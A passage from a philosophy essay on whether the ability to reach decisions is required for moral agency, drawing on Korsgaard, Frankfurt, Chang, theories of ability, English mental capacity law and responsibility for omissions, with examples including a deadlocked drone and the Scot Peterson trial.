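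One of Korsgaard's examples shows that a person can be disunified without being indecisive. A student called Jeremy sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window, but before he can find it inside he meets a friend, who takes him to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, so he leaves without his beer and goes home, where he is in too much pain to study. Korsgaard considers Jeremy badly unified because each of his impulses undermines the one before. But he makes at least four decisions in one evening, all promptly, so he would do well on even the strict version of the decision condition.

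The critical notice also points out that reflection has no natural end. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, then question the principle she used to answer, and so on. Korsgaard replies that some principles are built into the activity of deciding and need no further support. The critical notice suggests a simpler explanation, which is that most people escape Hamlet's indecision by breaking off and acting as best they can when events press them. If this is right, getting stuck is "something of an occupational hazard" for reflective agents. It would be odd to treat it as proof that a being isn't one, since a being that couldn't reflect on its motives would never get stuck this way.

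### Making up one's mind

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, also thinks that deciding depends on a capacity for self-reflection. To decide is to make up one's mind, which requires the ability to stand back from one's own desires and then commit to some of them. An insect that dodges a swatting hand adjusts its path intelligently, and almost always in time, but in Frankfurt's view it decides nothing. So a machine could respond on time in every situation and still not meet Frankfurt's requirement.

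He comes closest to the decision condition when he discusses responsibility. Animals and small children act on whichever impulse is strongest, without caring what sort of creature this makes them. People become responsible, he argues, only when they look at their own attitudes and "arrive at some resolution" about them. This process need not be slow or even fully conscious.

Suppose a woman wants to act out of generosity but acts out of envy. Frankfurt would say that her will is not free on this occasion, because the desire that moves her is not the one she wants to be moved by. Still, she has decided which desire she wants to act on, which a deeply ambivalent person has not done. For example, a father offered a job abroad may want to be someone who puts his work first and also someone who puts his children first. He sees both wishes as his own and has no settled view about which should take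 priority.

Frankfurt believes that ambivalence can be seriously disabling. But he also thinks that, except in extreme forms, it is too common to count as an illness and is part of the human condition. He can't mean that ambivalent people aren't agents, since that would rule out nearly everyone.

Endless deliberation doesn't always involve ambivalence. The woman at the pond wholeheartedly wants to save the child, and is stuck only on how to do it. Frankfurt's account doesn't imply that her will is divided. If the father never makes up his mind, his will lacks unity on this question, and if he stays home only because the offer expires, his staying doesn't result from anything he resolved. He is still a responsible person, because he has taken a stand on many other motives. Frankfurt's account would exclude only a being that never reached any resolution about what moves it.

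### Deciding while still torn

Other philosophers think Frankfurt and Korsgaard ask for too much unity. Coates's *In Praise of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence doesn't prevent people from resolving their wills and needn't make them defeat their own aims. The father could decide to accept the job and work hard at it without being wholehearted, because he would still feel that the other life was just as much his. *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) goes further and argues that being true to oneself sometimes requires a radical ambivalence that even critics of Frankfurt, such as David Velleman, wanted to exclude.

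These replies weaken Frankfurt's ideal more than they weaken the decision condition. Coates defends ambivalence partly by arguing that ambivalent people can still settle what to do, which suggests that being unable to settle it would be a more serious problem than ambivalence. The father who takes the job with mixed feelings meets the condition just as well as one who has no regrets.

### Leaving a question open

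It can be reasonable not to settle a question. A jury that finds the evidence evenly balanced acquits the defendant without settling whether he did it. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of essays by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Pettigrew explains that she saw the presumption of innocence as a second-order decision, or a decision about how to decide. Society has agreed in advance to acquit when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, because it would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Moral questions can stay open in the same way. Someone may be unsure all her life whether eating meat is wrong, and stop eating it in case it is.

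In these examples the open question is about what is true or right, and the people still decide what to do. But people can reasonably leave a practical question open too. If the father has until Friday to answer the job offer, he may learn something useful by not deciding on Monday. Some practical questions never become pressing. A woman might never settle whether to write to a friend she quarrelled with decades ago, and it may not matter much to either of them. So the condition should apply only in circumstances where something important depends on reaching a decision.

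### When reasons do not rank the options

Sometimes people keep deliberating because they are looking for a ranking of their options that doesn't exist. *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (Chang, 2012) gives the example of a single parent who is offered a dream job in another city while the children are thriving where they are. The reasons on each side don't seem to determine what the parent should do.

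Chang argues that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose you taste rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet, and neither tastes better to you. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to the ice cream would make it taste better than the sorbet. But when you add marshmallows, which improve the ice cream, it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet, so the two weren't equal to begin with. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain this, since you are the authority on how things taste to you.

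Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable, which means that no positive value relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Chang disagrees. She thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. If they weren't, a person could only "plump" for one, selecting it for no reason and not as a rational agent. But someone who chooses law over writing novels may have a reason, such as needing the money. Many of life's most important decisions are also hard, and Chang finds it implausible that people stop being rational agents whenever they make one.

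Joseph Raz defends incomparability by rejecting Chang's assumption about justification. By Chang's account, Raz holds that when options are incomparable there is sufficient reason to choose either, and people can then go by what they want. If you want the banana more than the pear, you take the banana, and Raz adds that it would be irrational to take the pear. Chang asks how taking the pear could be irrational if there was sufficient reason to choose either fruit and, as Raz argues elsewhere, wanting something is not a reason to choose it.

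Whichever of them is right, people do make hard choices. The parent eventually takes the job or turns it down. An agent that could act only after finding that one option was better would get stuck on the first hard choice it met, however well it reasoned. The power to decide must therefore include some way of choosing when the reasons don't show that one option is better. Passamonti's argument assumes that a machine can't choose in such cases, because it has to find that one option is better before it can act.

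Plumping would also weaken the link between deciding and agency. Chang thinks that if the options in a hard choice were incomparable, choosing between them would take people outside rational agency. If hard choices did that, someone who settled one by plumping would meet the decision condition, but this would not show that they had acted as a rational agent.

### Picking

The simplest choices raise a similar problem. People offered a bowl of identical sweets will take one despite having no reason to prefer it to the others, and real donkeys do not starve between equal piles of hay as Buridan's ass does. Yet Leibniz, quoted in Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985), held that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", because a choice must have some reason behind it.

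In a 1977 paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser accepted that selecting an option without preferring it to the others isn't choosing, if choosing means acting on a difference in one's preferences, and called it picking. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that people pick often and that picking has the advantage of being easier than choosing. Pettigrew explains that people pick even when the options aren't identical, because they often don't know the differences or don't care about them. Many people avoid picking by adopting a rule, such as always taking the left-hand tin of soup.

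Picking isn't always trivial. If two strangers are drowning at the same distance and a rescuer has one lifebelt, she may have no reason to throw it to one rather than the other, but she has a very strong reason to throw it. Stone concludes in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that the two are equally desirable in the right circumstances. Picking counts as a decision under the decision condition because it settles what to do.

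It fits Korsgaard's account less neatly, because she describes deliberation as choosing between desires for reasons, and the rescuer has no reason to choose one stranger over the other. Korsgaard could say that the rescuer's principle is to save someone, and that this is enough to make the throw her own action even though nothing explains why she chose that stranger.

Ullmann-Margalit also describes people who transform their lives without seeing themselves as making a decision. Converts typically feel that they have no alternative. She suspects that this was true of the Apostles when they left their families to follow Jesus, and of Tolstoy when he went to live among peasants. Such people are still agents, so an agent can act on a very important matter without first treating it as a choice. Because converts never regard the matter as undecided, they haven't failed to decide it.

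### Three rescuers and a boat

Groups are a useful test because they deliberate in the open. Korsgaard distinguishes a nation, whose people share a history and traditions, from a state, whose citizens have adopted a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions. On her view, people who adopt such procedures make themselves into a single agent. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, similarly argues that a group controls what it does if it can bring options before itself, evaluate them, choose one and carry it out, and if its doing so isn't solely a matter of what its members do. Here Courtenage follows Christian List and Philip Pettit, who think that voting procedures can make a group an agent in its own right.

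Voting can also leave a group with no answer. Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to send a boat to a flooded house. All three agree that they should send it if someone is alive in the house and the boat can get there safely, and otherwise not. They vote as follows:

| | Is someone alive there? | Can the boat get there safely? | Should we send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
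| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee's majority views are inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. By two votes to one, the committee believes that someone is alive, that the boat can get there safely, and that it shouldn't send the boat. If its rules require it to follow the majority on every question and to act only on consistent views, it can't act.

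List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that a group's views will be complete and consistent if the procedure must accept any consistent views that members may hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

The committee can reach a decision by giving up one of these demands. It could vote only on the first two questions and work out the third from the results, and it would then send the boat even though two of the three members are against it. Or it could vote only on whether to send the boat, and the boat would stay. Either procedure gives a decision whatever the members think, as long as they all vote. But the procedures give opposite decisions here, so the committee needs to choose one before the flood. Similarly, an individual whose commitments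 conflict may have to give one up before she can act.

### Whether a deadlocked committee is still an agent

Suppose the committee has no such procedure, and argues until the house collapses. It has failed badly, but it still seems to be an agent. Last month it bought the boat and hired a crew, and next month it may settle its budget. It has a working way of making decisions, which failed on a question it wasn't designed for. If the committee had never been able to agree on anything, it would be more natural to describe it as three separate people than as an agent.

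Some deadlocks are decisions. Many committees have a rule that a motion fails if the vote is tied. If four members split two against two under this rule, the group has settled the matter in a way it chose in advance, much as a jury does when it acquits. Without a rule for ties, the same vote leaves the matter unsettled.

Someone who accepts that a committee remains an agent despite an occasional deadlock needs a reason to be stricter with individuals, whether people or machines. Anyone who doubts that groups are agents can reject this comparison. Courtenage treats it as an empirical question whether a particular group has a structure that lets it choose, and the same seems true of a particular machine.

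### From these arguments to the capacity version

The arguments for making decision part of agency support the capacity version of the decision condition, but not the strict version. Korsgaard would consider a being with no way of settling what to do a heap of impulses, and Frankfurt would say it could never make up its mind. Both accounts allow for agents who sometimes fail to decide, and they would be hard to believe if they didn't, since people often fail to decide.

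Korsgaard's idea that unity comes in degrees does not imply that a being that decides less often is less of an agent, so it does not support the reliable version. Her degrees measure how well a way of choosing unifies a person, and Jeremy's case shows that a person can be poorly unified while deciding all the time. Her account does not indicate what share of questions an agent has to settle, so a threshold would need some other argument.

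Even the capacity version depends on the claim that agents must be unified to some extent, which the critical notice disputes. But this minimal unity is easier to accept than Korsgaard's full ideal. If a being could never settle on one course of action over another, it is hard to see how right and wrong could guide what it did.

The drone with three made-up commitments has this power, within limits. It can settle a conflict between any two of them because it has learned which outweighs the other. It gets stuck only when all three apply at once. It is like the committee in this way, which could have agreed about the boat if Ben and Carla had shared the same doubt.

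## How reliable the capacity to decide must be

Even if a moral agent must be able to decide, most definitions of moral agency leave open how often that ability may fail. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defines a moral agent as one that can "adequately" respond to moral reasons and is "generally" responsible for its actions. Both words allow some failures but do not specify how many.

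### General and specific abilities

A person can have a general ability to do something but lack the specific ability to do it on a particular occasion. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox, 2023) explains this common distinction with the example of the tennis player Rafael Nadal ill in bed. He keeps his general ability to serve at more than 110 miles an hour, though he can't serve at all just then. Specific abilities depend on the person's state as well as on having an opportunity. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) points out that a singer who freezes from nerves can't sing at that moment, even with a microphone in her hand.

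One failure to decide shows at most that a specific ability was missing, and it may not show even that. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions. Nor does one success prove a general ability, since a typist who once reached sixty words a minute by a fluke can't claim to type at that speed.

Many failures to decide are better evidence of inability than one, but the inability may be limited to certain situations. A commander who has frozen at ten fires may have lost the general ability to decide at fires, even though she runs the rest of her life as before. Even a lifetime without decisions can be misleading. If doctors kept a man sedated from birth, he would never decide anything, but he might have been able to if they had stopped the drug.

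### Ability as a rate of success

Jaster's theory makes the idea of a general ability more exact. Someone has the ability to do a thing if she does it in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Let I be the size of the set of relevant situations in which she intends to do it, and P the size of the part in which she succeeds. Her success rate is then

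P / I

and she has the ability if this rate is high enough. For a general ability, the relevant situations keep her stable features, such as her sense of balance, and vary the rest. For a specific ability, they also keep temporary facts such as a broken arm.

The success rate covers possible situations, so it can differ from an agent's track record. A machine that has been given only easy questions may have a perfect record but a poor success rate. The required rate also depends on why someone is asking. A woman who has driven only once or twice can truthfully say that she can drive if someone needs a car moved across an empty car park, but not if they need it driven across a crowded city.

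Details such as the length of someone's hair can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible situations, and nobody can find the rate by counting them. Jaster proposes measuring regions of similar situations instead, but she leaves the choice of measure open.

Storrs-Fox's main objection is that this rate leaves out failures that happen before the agent tries. Emma can take a red sweet only by trying to take it, and whenever she tries, she succeeds. But there is a small chance that a slip in her brain will distract her before she tries. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that this happens in 50 of 1,000 situations. She tries in the other 950 and succeeds every time, so her success rate is 100%, although she failed to take the sweet 50 times. Counting intentions instead, as Jaster does, has the same problem, because a slip can also stop an intention from forming.

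This objection is particularly serious for decisions, because someone who deliberates forever never forms an intention to take any of the options. If an operator were still undecided when the missile hit, that case would not count when assessing his ability to call off strikes. Jaster's theory can avoid this problem. For things that people do without intending to, such as digesting, she counts the cases where a trigger occurs instead of those where the person has an intention. If the trigger for a decision is a moral question about what to do, the undecided operator counts as a failure. The result is very close to the reliable version of the decision condition, except that the required share of successes depends on the context.

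Storrs-Fox would instead measure ability by how easily someone who succeeds could have failed unintentionally. This excludes deliberate failures, such as when a golfer misses a putt to cheer up her opponent. It would also, rightly, exclude cases where someone puts off a decision on purpose.

Jaster tentatively suggests measuring the ability to form an intention by what people do when they have an overriding reason to form it. Storrs-Fox replies that someone might fail to form an intention because the reason for it was so strong, yet form the same intention easily on an ordinary day. So a test that used only emergencies could underestimate a person's general ability to decide.

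### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza argue that an agent has the control needed to be responsible for an action only if the action comes from a process of the agent's own, such as ordinary deliberation, that is moderately responsive to reasons. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes this as a middle standard. Requiring people to respond to every sufficient reason would be too strict, but a shoplifter isn't responsible merely because one odd reason would have stopped him.

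Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain that Fischer and Ravizza's standard is much stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. The reasons an agent would recognise must form an understandable pattern. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 should be able to see that $5 million would be too much, and she would fail the standard if she saw this but not that $6 million was also too much. To meet the requirement for acting on reasons, she needs only one possible situation in which the same process leads her to recognise a sufficient reason to do something else and to do it for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza ask for so little here because they think the power to react to reasons is "all of a piece", so a process that can react to one such reason can react to any.

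Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, apply the standard to Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport after promising to. She knew she ought to go, and she would have left her flat if it had been on fire, so she meets the standard and is responsible to some extent. But they think she is less responsible than Thomas, who broke the same promise because he wanted to watch a film. In their view, how responsible someone is depends partly on how different things would have to be for them to act on a sufficient reason. Someone who often fails to decide might similarly be less responsible without ceasing to be a moral agent.

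Fischer and Ravizza's standard requires least of an agent in turning a reason into a choice. Their theory therefore fits the capacity version of the decision condition much better than it fits a demand for a high rate of decisions. Some philosophers think Fischer and Ravizza require too little here. According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), Alfred Mele considers this part of the standard inadequate, and Coates and Swenson report Michael McKenna's suggestion that one possible situation should not be enough.

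Todd and Tognazzini's objection concerns the recognition of reasons. They imagine Tony, who sees that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, can't see this about yours. He slaps you to amuse a friend. He recognises so many other reasons that he seems to meet the standard, yet it seems unfair to blame him for failing to act on a reason he couldn't see. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that his pattern of recognition isn't understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping someone else, Jessica, either, even though he knows that her pain is a reason not to. Todd and Tognazzini would also require that the agent be able to recognise the reason that is actually present.

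### Four cases

A fire commander with twenty years' experience freezes once, at a collapsed building. Her success rate is still high, so on Jaster's theory she keeps the general ability to decide, even if panic removed the specific ability that afternoon. Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives a similar result. If her panicked deliberation is the same kind of process as her usual deliberation, that process responds to reasons in plenty of situations. If it is a different process, the panic may excuse her on this occasion, but her usual deliberation is unimpaired.

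A man who understood the reasons on both sides of every question but could never choose would be far worse off than Damasio's patients, who made many decisions. His success rate would be zero. If he couldn't even form an intention to choose, I would also be zero and the rate would be undefined. Jaster's theory would still exclude him, because it requires at least one relevant situation in which the intention occurs. Fischer and Ravizza's theory would exclude him because he never acts on the reasons he recognises. Excluding him seems correct, although he might understand morality better than most people.

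A machine that very rarely fails to halt is more like the commander. It passes both tests for deciding, though this doesn't show that it recognises moral reasons. One difference is that panic wears off, whereas a machine that runs a fixed program without randomness, if it gets stuck on an input once, will get stuck whenever it receives that input in the same state. It therefore lacks the specific ability to respond each time this happens, but this hardly affects its general ability to decide.

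The hardest case is a machine that always fails on one kind of question, such as the drone with three made-up commitments that gets stuck only when all three apply. Jaster can say that the drone has a general ability to settle moral conflicts but cannot settle this kind, just as someone can be good at languages but unable to learn Finnish.

The drone is harder for Fischer and Ravizza's account to handle. If the power to act on reasons were a single general capacity, a drone that could act on its commitments when two applied could also act on them when all three did, and it can't. Todd and Tognazzini's extra requirement doesn't help, because the drone recognises all three reasons and fails only to turn them into a choice. A similar requirement, that the process be able to reach a decision on the reasons actually present, would cover this case. The drone would then fail the test for threefold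 conflicts but could still pass it elsewhere. The example of Tony and Jessica supports limiting the failure to those conflicts, since a blind spot in one area doesn't cancel someone's responsibility everywhere else.

### Two in a hundred and one in a million

Suppose the condition is about rates, and a person fails to decide in time in 2 of 100 emergencies while a machine fails in 1 of a million. The strict version excludes both. Under the reliable version, the person passes only if the threshold for timely decisions is 98% or lower. Any threshold that admits the person also admits the machine, which decides in time in 99.9999% of emergencies, but a threshold of 99.9% would admit only the machine.

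These are track records, and 100 emergencies is a small sample, so the person's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The machine's could be as high as six in a million. But even the person's lowest plausible rate is hundreds of times the machine's highest. So if both face the same mix of emergencies, the rarity of failures is not a reason to count the person as a moral agent and not the machine.

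However, the machine and the person may not face the same mix of emergencies. Suppose the machine has handled ten million emergencies and failed in ten, the same rate as before. Suppose also that all its failures were in conflicts between lives, where saving one person means losing another. The person's two failures were also in such conflicts, but she faced them much more often.

| | All emergencies | Conflicts between lives | Other emergencies |
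|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 failures in 100 | 2 in 20 | 0 in 80 |
| Machine | 10 failures in 10 million | 10 in 10 | 0 in 9,999,990 |

The machine has never settled a conflict between lives, while the person has settled 90% of hers. Let w be the share of emergencies that are conflicts between lives. The machine fails in all of these and in no others, so its overall failure rate is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

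The machine's failure rate of one in a million therefore measures only how rarely it met such conflicts, and it is lower than the person's only because the machine's work was easier. The person's rate is 0.1w, so she would fail a tenth as often as the machine if both faced the same mix of cases. In an ambulance control room where one call in fifty was a conflict between lives, the machine would fail on 2% of calls and the person on 0.2%.

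### Which circumstances count

An obvious remedy is to require a good success rate for each important kind of question, instead of a good average. Jaster allows for something similar when she discusses how well people do things, rather than how often they succeed. She suggests that in some contexts we might judge an emergency doctor by how few of her patients die, not by how many recover completely. By such a standard, the machine fails no matter how many easy questions it answers.

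This remedy makes the result depend on how we divide questions into kinds. If the kinds can be as narrow as we like, one could be "emergencies just like the ones in which she froze", and the person has failed in all of those. Buridan's principle implies that people and machines all have some narrow range of cases like this, so requiring them to do well on every kind, however narrow, would bring back the strict version. We should choose the kinds for their moral importance, before looking at where the failures fell. Conflicts between lives would qualify, but people could reasonably disagree about whether choosing between two patients and choosing between two drowning swimmers belong to the same kind.

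It is also unclear whether failing on an important kind of question disqualifies anyone from moral agency. Many parents would be unable to choose which of their two children to save, and nobody would conclude from this that they weren't moral agents. The machine's record is a strong reason to keep it out of the ambulance control room. But anyone who takes that record to show that the machine isn't a moral agent would have to explain why failing to resolve these conflicts counts more against its moral agency than against the parents'.

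### How English law treats an inability to decide

Courts and doctors in England and Wales often have to establish whether someone can make a decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if, at the relevant time, they can't decide it for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of their mind or brain. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* state that the definition focuses on the particular time and matter, "not on any theoretical ability to make decisions generally". Capacity in this sense is what philosophers call a specific ability. A person may have capacity to choose where to live but not to manage investments, and capacity can come and go.

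Under the Act, a person can make a decision only if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision. The relevant information includes what is likely to happen by default if they fail to decide. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone can't decide. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance causes their inability to decide, so a healthy woman who spends months unable to choose between two job offers does not lack capacity.

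The Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997), which predates the Act, considers panic and indecision. Miss MB was forty weeks pregnant, and her baby was lying feet first. Her doctors put the risk to the baby from a vaginal birth at 50%. She wanted a caesarean but was terrified of needles. She agreed to have the anaesthetic through a mask, lay down on the operating table, saw the mask and pushed it away. A judge ruled that evening that the doctors could go ahead without her consent, and the Court of Appeal dismissed her appeal at about one in the morning. Later that morning she signed a consent form and cooperated fully, and her son was born healthy.

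The judges wrote that "panic, indecisiveness and irrationality in themselves do not as such amount to incompetence", though they may be evidence of it. Fear of an operation can be a rational reason to refuse it, but fear can also paralyse the will. The judges accepted a psychiatrist's evidence that, at the moment of panic, Miss MB could think only of the needle or mask, and concluded that she was "temporarily incompetent". This was closer to freezing than to decision inertia, because she had not been comparing options endlessly. If she had been competent, the same gesture would have been a refusal that the doctors had to obey, even if the baby died.

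The judges also held that more serious decisions require greater capacity. This resembles Jaster's view that the required level of ability depends on the context, and it seems sensible for machines. A hospital might accept a machine that sometimes failed to decide when ordering bandages, but not one that sometimes failed to decide when allocating ventilators. However, the law applies its standard to one decision at a time and doesn't require a patient to have reached a decision in some share of earlier cases.

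### Why legal capacity is not moral agency

A finding that someone lacks capacity allows others to act for her in her best interests. It doesn't settle whether she has moral duties or is generally responsible for what she does. Miss MB lacked capacity that night and was able to consent the next morning, but it would be strange to say she had stopped being a moral agent for a few hours.

The legal test also requires the ability to communicate a decision, so a patient with locked-in syndrome who can't even blink to signal yes or no counts as unable to make one. The Explanatory Notes say such a patient can probably still understand and weigh information, so he may well have decided what he wants.

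In Re MB the judges presumed that every adult has capacity unless the evidence shows otherwise. Passamonti's strict version does the opposite for machines and requires a guarantee in advance. The legal presumption protects people's right to control their own lives and bodies, so it gives no reason to presume that a machine can decide. But the law's focus on one matter at one time could be useful to a hospital deciding whether a machine may allocate ventilators on a particular night. The answer might be no on Monday, because of a fault, and yes on Tuesday, and nobody would conclude from the change that the machine had become a moral agent.

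## Who answers for what happens when no decision is reached

Suppose a hospital lets a machine allocate its ventilators. The machine deliberates all night over two patients, and one of them dies before it reaches a decision. Nobody decided that this patient should go without, but the family will still want to know who is to blame. The same question arises when a person fails to decide, and philosophers discuss it under responsibility for omissions.

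### When not acting is blameworthy

An omission is a failure to do something. When a child drowns in a pond, almost everyone in the world has failed to save the child, but it makes sense to blame only people who could have helped and could be expected to. The expectation may come from a promise, a job or ordinary decency. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, list two excuses that philosophers widely accept. One is that the person couldn't help it, and the other is that the person didn't know what would happen and couldn't have been expected to know.

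It is harder to say what "could have helped" means. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, proposes that someone is responsible for not doing a thing only if they could have done it had they intended to. He applies this to a case from Fischer and Ravizza, in which John sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Clarke thinks John isn't responsible for not saving the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. People who cause their own inability are an exception. If John had released the sharks the day before to make sure that nobody could rescue a child, their presence would not excuse him.

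Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can cause anything. The child would drown whether John strolled along the beach or sat down, so it seems wrong to say that his strolling caused the death. Some philosophers reply that his failure to jump in caused it. Clarke designed his test to work whichever side is right. A person may therefore have to answer for an outcome even if it is unclear whether they caused it.

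### Three ways of standing still

Someone who stands on the bank while a child drowns may have chosen to do nothing, may have run out of time while deliberating, or may have been unable to deliberate at all. The first case is the easiest to judge. On Clarke's account, a person is responsible for not helping if she is responsible for deciding not to help, had the power to intend to help, and would have been able to help if she had intended to. A woman who coldly decides to let the child drown, with a lifebelt within reach, normally meets all three conditions.

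The woman who is still comparing her options never decided against helping. Clarke counts her failure to decide as an omission too, and gives the example of someone who means to decide well before a deadline whether to attend a conference and finds, when the day comes, that they haven't. But his test is hard to apply here because, although a person can intend to make up her mind, it hardly makes sense to intend to decide *to* throw the lifebelt. Anyone who intended that would already have more or less decided. Clarke considers asking instead whether she would have been able to decide to throw it if she had intended to settle the question, but he leaves open whether this is the right requirement.

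If it is, the woman at the pond is probably responsible, since she could have resolved to choose by the count of five. Damasio's patient with the diary may not have been, because he was trying to choose a date and apparently couldn't. Even if the woman is responsible, most people would blame her less than the woman who coldly let the child drown, because she cared about the child. Cyr's *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* quotes Clarke's remark that omissions show what we care about, and sometimes what we don't care about enough.

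A woman too shocked to think can truthfully say that she couldn't help it, which normally excuses her for that afternoon.

### Blame for an earlier choice

An excuse like this can fail if the person is to blame for needing it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call it tracing when we base blame on an earlier moment when the person was in control. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains why many of them rely on it. If responsibility requires the capacity to respond to moral reasons, a very drunk driver seems to escape blame, unless he is responsible for losing that capacity.

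Tracing applies naturally to indecision. A fire commander who freezes at a collapsed building may be to blame if she skipped the training that would have prepared her. A committee still arguing when the flood arrives may be to blame for meeting so late.

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many cases that seem to support tracing conflict with the requirement that people know what they are doing. Suppose a boy gets into the habit of letting his brother make every choice for him, and twenty years later he hesitates too long while a swimmer drowns. As a boy, he couldn't have known that his habit would lead to this. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. Fischer and Tognazzini defend tracing by arguing that a person need only have been able to foresee the general kind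 of outcome, not the exact one. This seems right about the commander, since anyone who skips emergency training can foresee hesitating in some emergency, but it is less convincing about the boy.

Blame for an omission that the agent never decided on may not always have to be traced to an earlier fault. Clarke suggests that someone who simply forgets to buy milk might be directly responsible for not buying it, provided nothing interfered with their thinking and they could have bought it if they had meant to. If so, the woman at the pond might be to blame for the hesitation itself, even if she had done nothing wrong beforehand.

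### Whether indecision gives omissions a special excuse

Coren argues that Buridan's principle creates an asymmetry between responsibility for omissions and for actions. No one can guarantee to decide within a given time, so someone who fails to act because she stayed undecided too long may not be to blame. Someone who acts on a decision can't use this excuse, because she did decide. Coren thinks it would also be odd to call the omission wrong but blameless, since the undecided person behaved just as the principle allows.

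Cyr's argument against a different asymmetry is relevant here. Many philosophers believe that people can be responsible for unavoidable actions but not for unavoidable omissions. Suppose a man rescues a child, and an observer who can control his thoughts would have made him do it if he had seriously considered refusing. The man deserves credit, although he couldn't have done otherwise. The case can then be changed in small steps. First, a lazy man, John, ignores the child, and the observer would have stopped him from forming any intention to help. Next, the observer can't control John's thoughts but would have released sharks from a pen if John had jumped in. Finally, the sharks are already loose. Cyr thinks that none of these changes affects responsibility, so he concludes that John is responsible for not saving the child even in the last case.

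Clarke would say that one of the changes does matter, because the lazy man whose thoughts are being watched could have saved the child if he had intended to, and the man facing sharks could not. Cyr reports that people's reactions to the shark case are mixed, so intuitions don't settle the dispute.

For Cyr, an inability excuses someone only if it helps to explain what happened. If armed robbers keep a bank customer from reaching the alarm, their guns explain why he doesn't press it, but the sharks don't explain why John stayed on the beach. Cyr extends this to mathematics. If Smith thinks he could prove some claim but decides not to, he may be responsible for not proving it, even if the claim is false and so can't be proved.

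By this test, Buridan's principle excuses far fewer people than Coren's argument might suggest. The principle implies that nobody can be sure of deciding in time, but not that a particular person was unable to. A driver who daydreamed at the railway crossing can't appeal to the principle, because it doesn't explain his delay. A driver whose reasons were so finely balanced that he kept changing his mind has a better excuse, though his responsibility might still trace back to his choice not to stop well short of the line.

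Even then, the excuse of indecision covers actions as well as omissions. The hesitating driver's car ends up on the track because he set off and then braked. If the collision kills his passenger, his indecision excuses those actions as much as it excuses his failure to stay put. What matters is whether the harm follows from a decision or from the lack of one.

### The trial of Scot Peterson

On 14 February 2018, a former student, Nikolas Cruz, killed 14 students and three staff members at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The shooting lasted about six minutes. Scot Peterson was the armed sheriff's deputy assigned to the school.

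According to Sentinel Colorado (2023), security videos showed that Peterson left his office 36 seconds after the shooting began and reached the building about a minute later, in a cart with two unarmed guards. Cruz was at the far end of the ground-floor hallway, firing a rifle. Peterson, who had no bullet-resistant vest, did not open the door. He took cover 75 feet away with his gun drawn and stayed there long after the shooting had ended, for 40 minutes according to Sentinel Colorado and 48 according to WLRN's *Jury finds Scot Peterson not guilty in Parkland school shooting* (2023).

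Cruz had already killed 11 people on the ground floor. Prosecutors charged Peterson only over the ten people Cruz shot on the top floor more than a minute after Peterson approached the building. Six of them died. ASIS International's *Florida Jury Acquits Former Parkland SRO of All Charges* lists seven counts of child neglect, three of culpable negligence and one of perjury. The neglect charges, over the children, were felonies, and the negligence charges, over the adults, were misdemeanours. Peterson faced up to 95 years in prison (Pereira, 2023, *Parkland school resource officer, who allegedly fled shooting, found not guilty*).

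The neglect charges relied on a new legal theory that a deputy assigned to a school is a "caregiver" under Florida's child neglect law. To convict, jurors also had to find that Peterson had failed to make a "reasonable effort" to protect the children or had failed to provide necessary care. A training supervisor testified that Peterson had not followed the procedure for confronting a gunman. A prosecutor said in her closing argument that Peterson "chose to run", and that even his presence in the building could have distracted Cruz and given people time to escape.

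The defence argued that Peterson did what he could with the information he had. He has said that he would have confronted Cruz, but echoes kept him from telling where the shots were coming from. He did not testify, but his lawyer, Mark Eiglarsh, called deputies, students and teachers who hadn't thought the shots were coming from that building. Eiglarsh also argued that nobody knew there was only one gunman, and that a faulty radio system had kept Peterson from hearing what other officers knew. The jury deliberated for 19 hours over four days and acquitted him of every charge on 29 June 2023.

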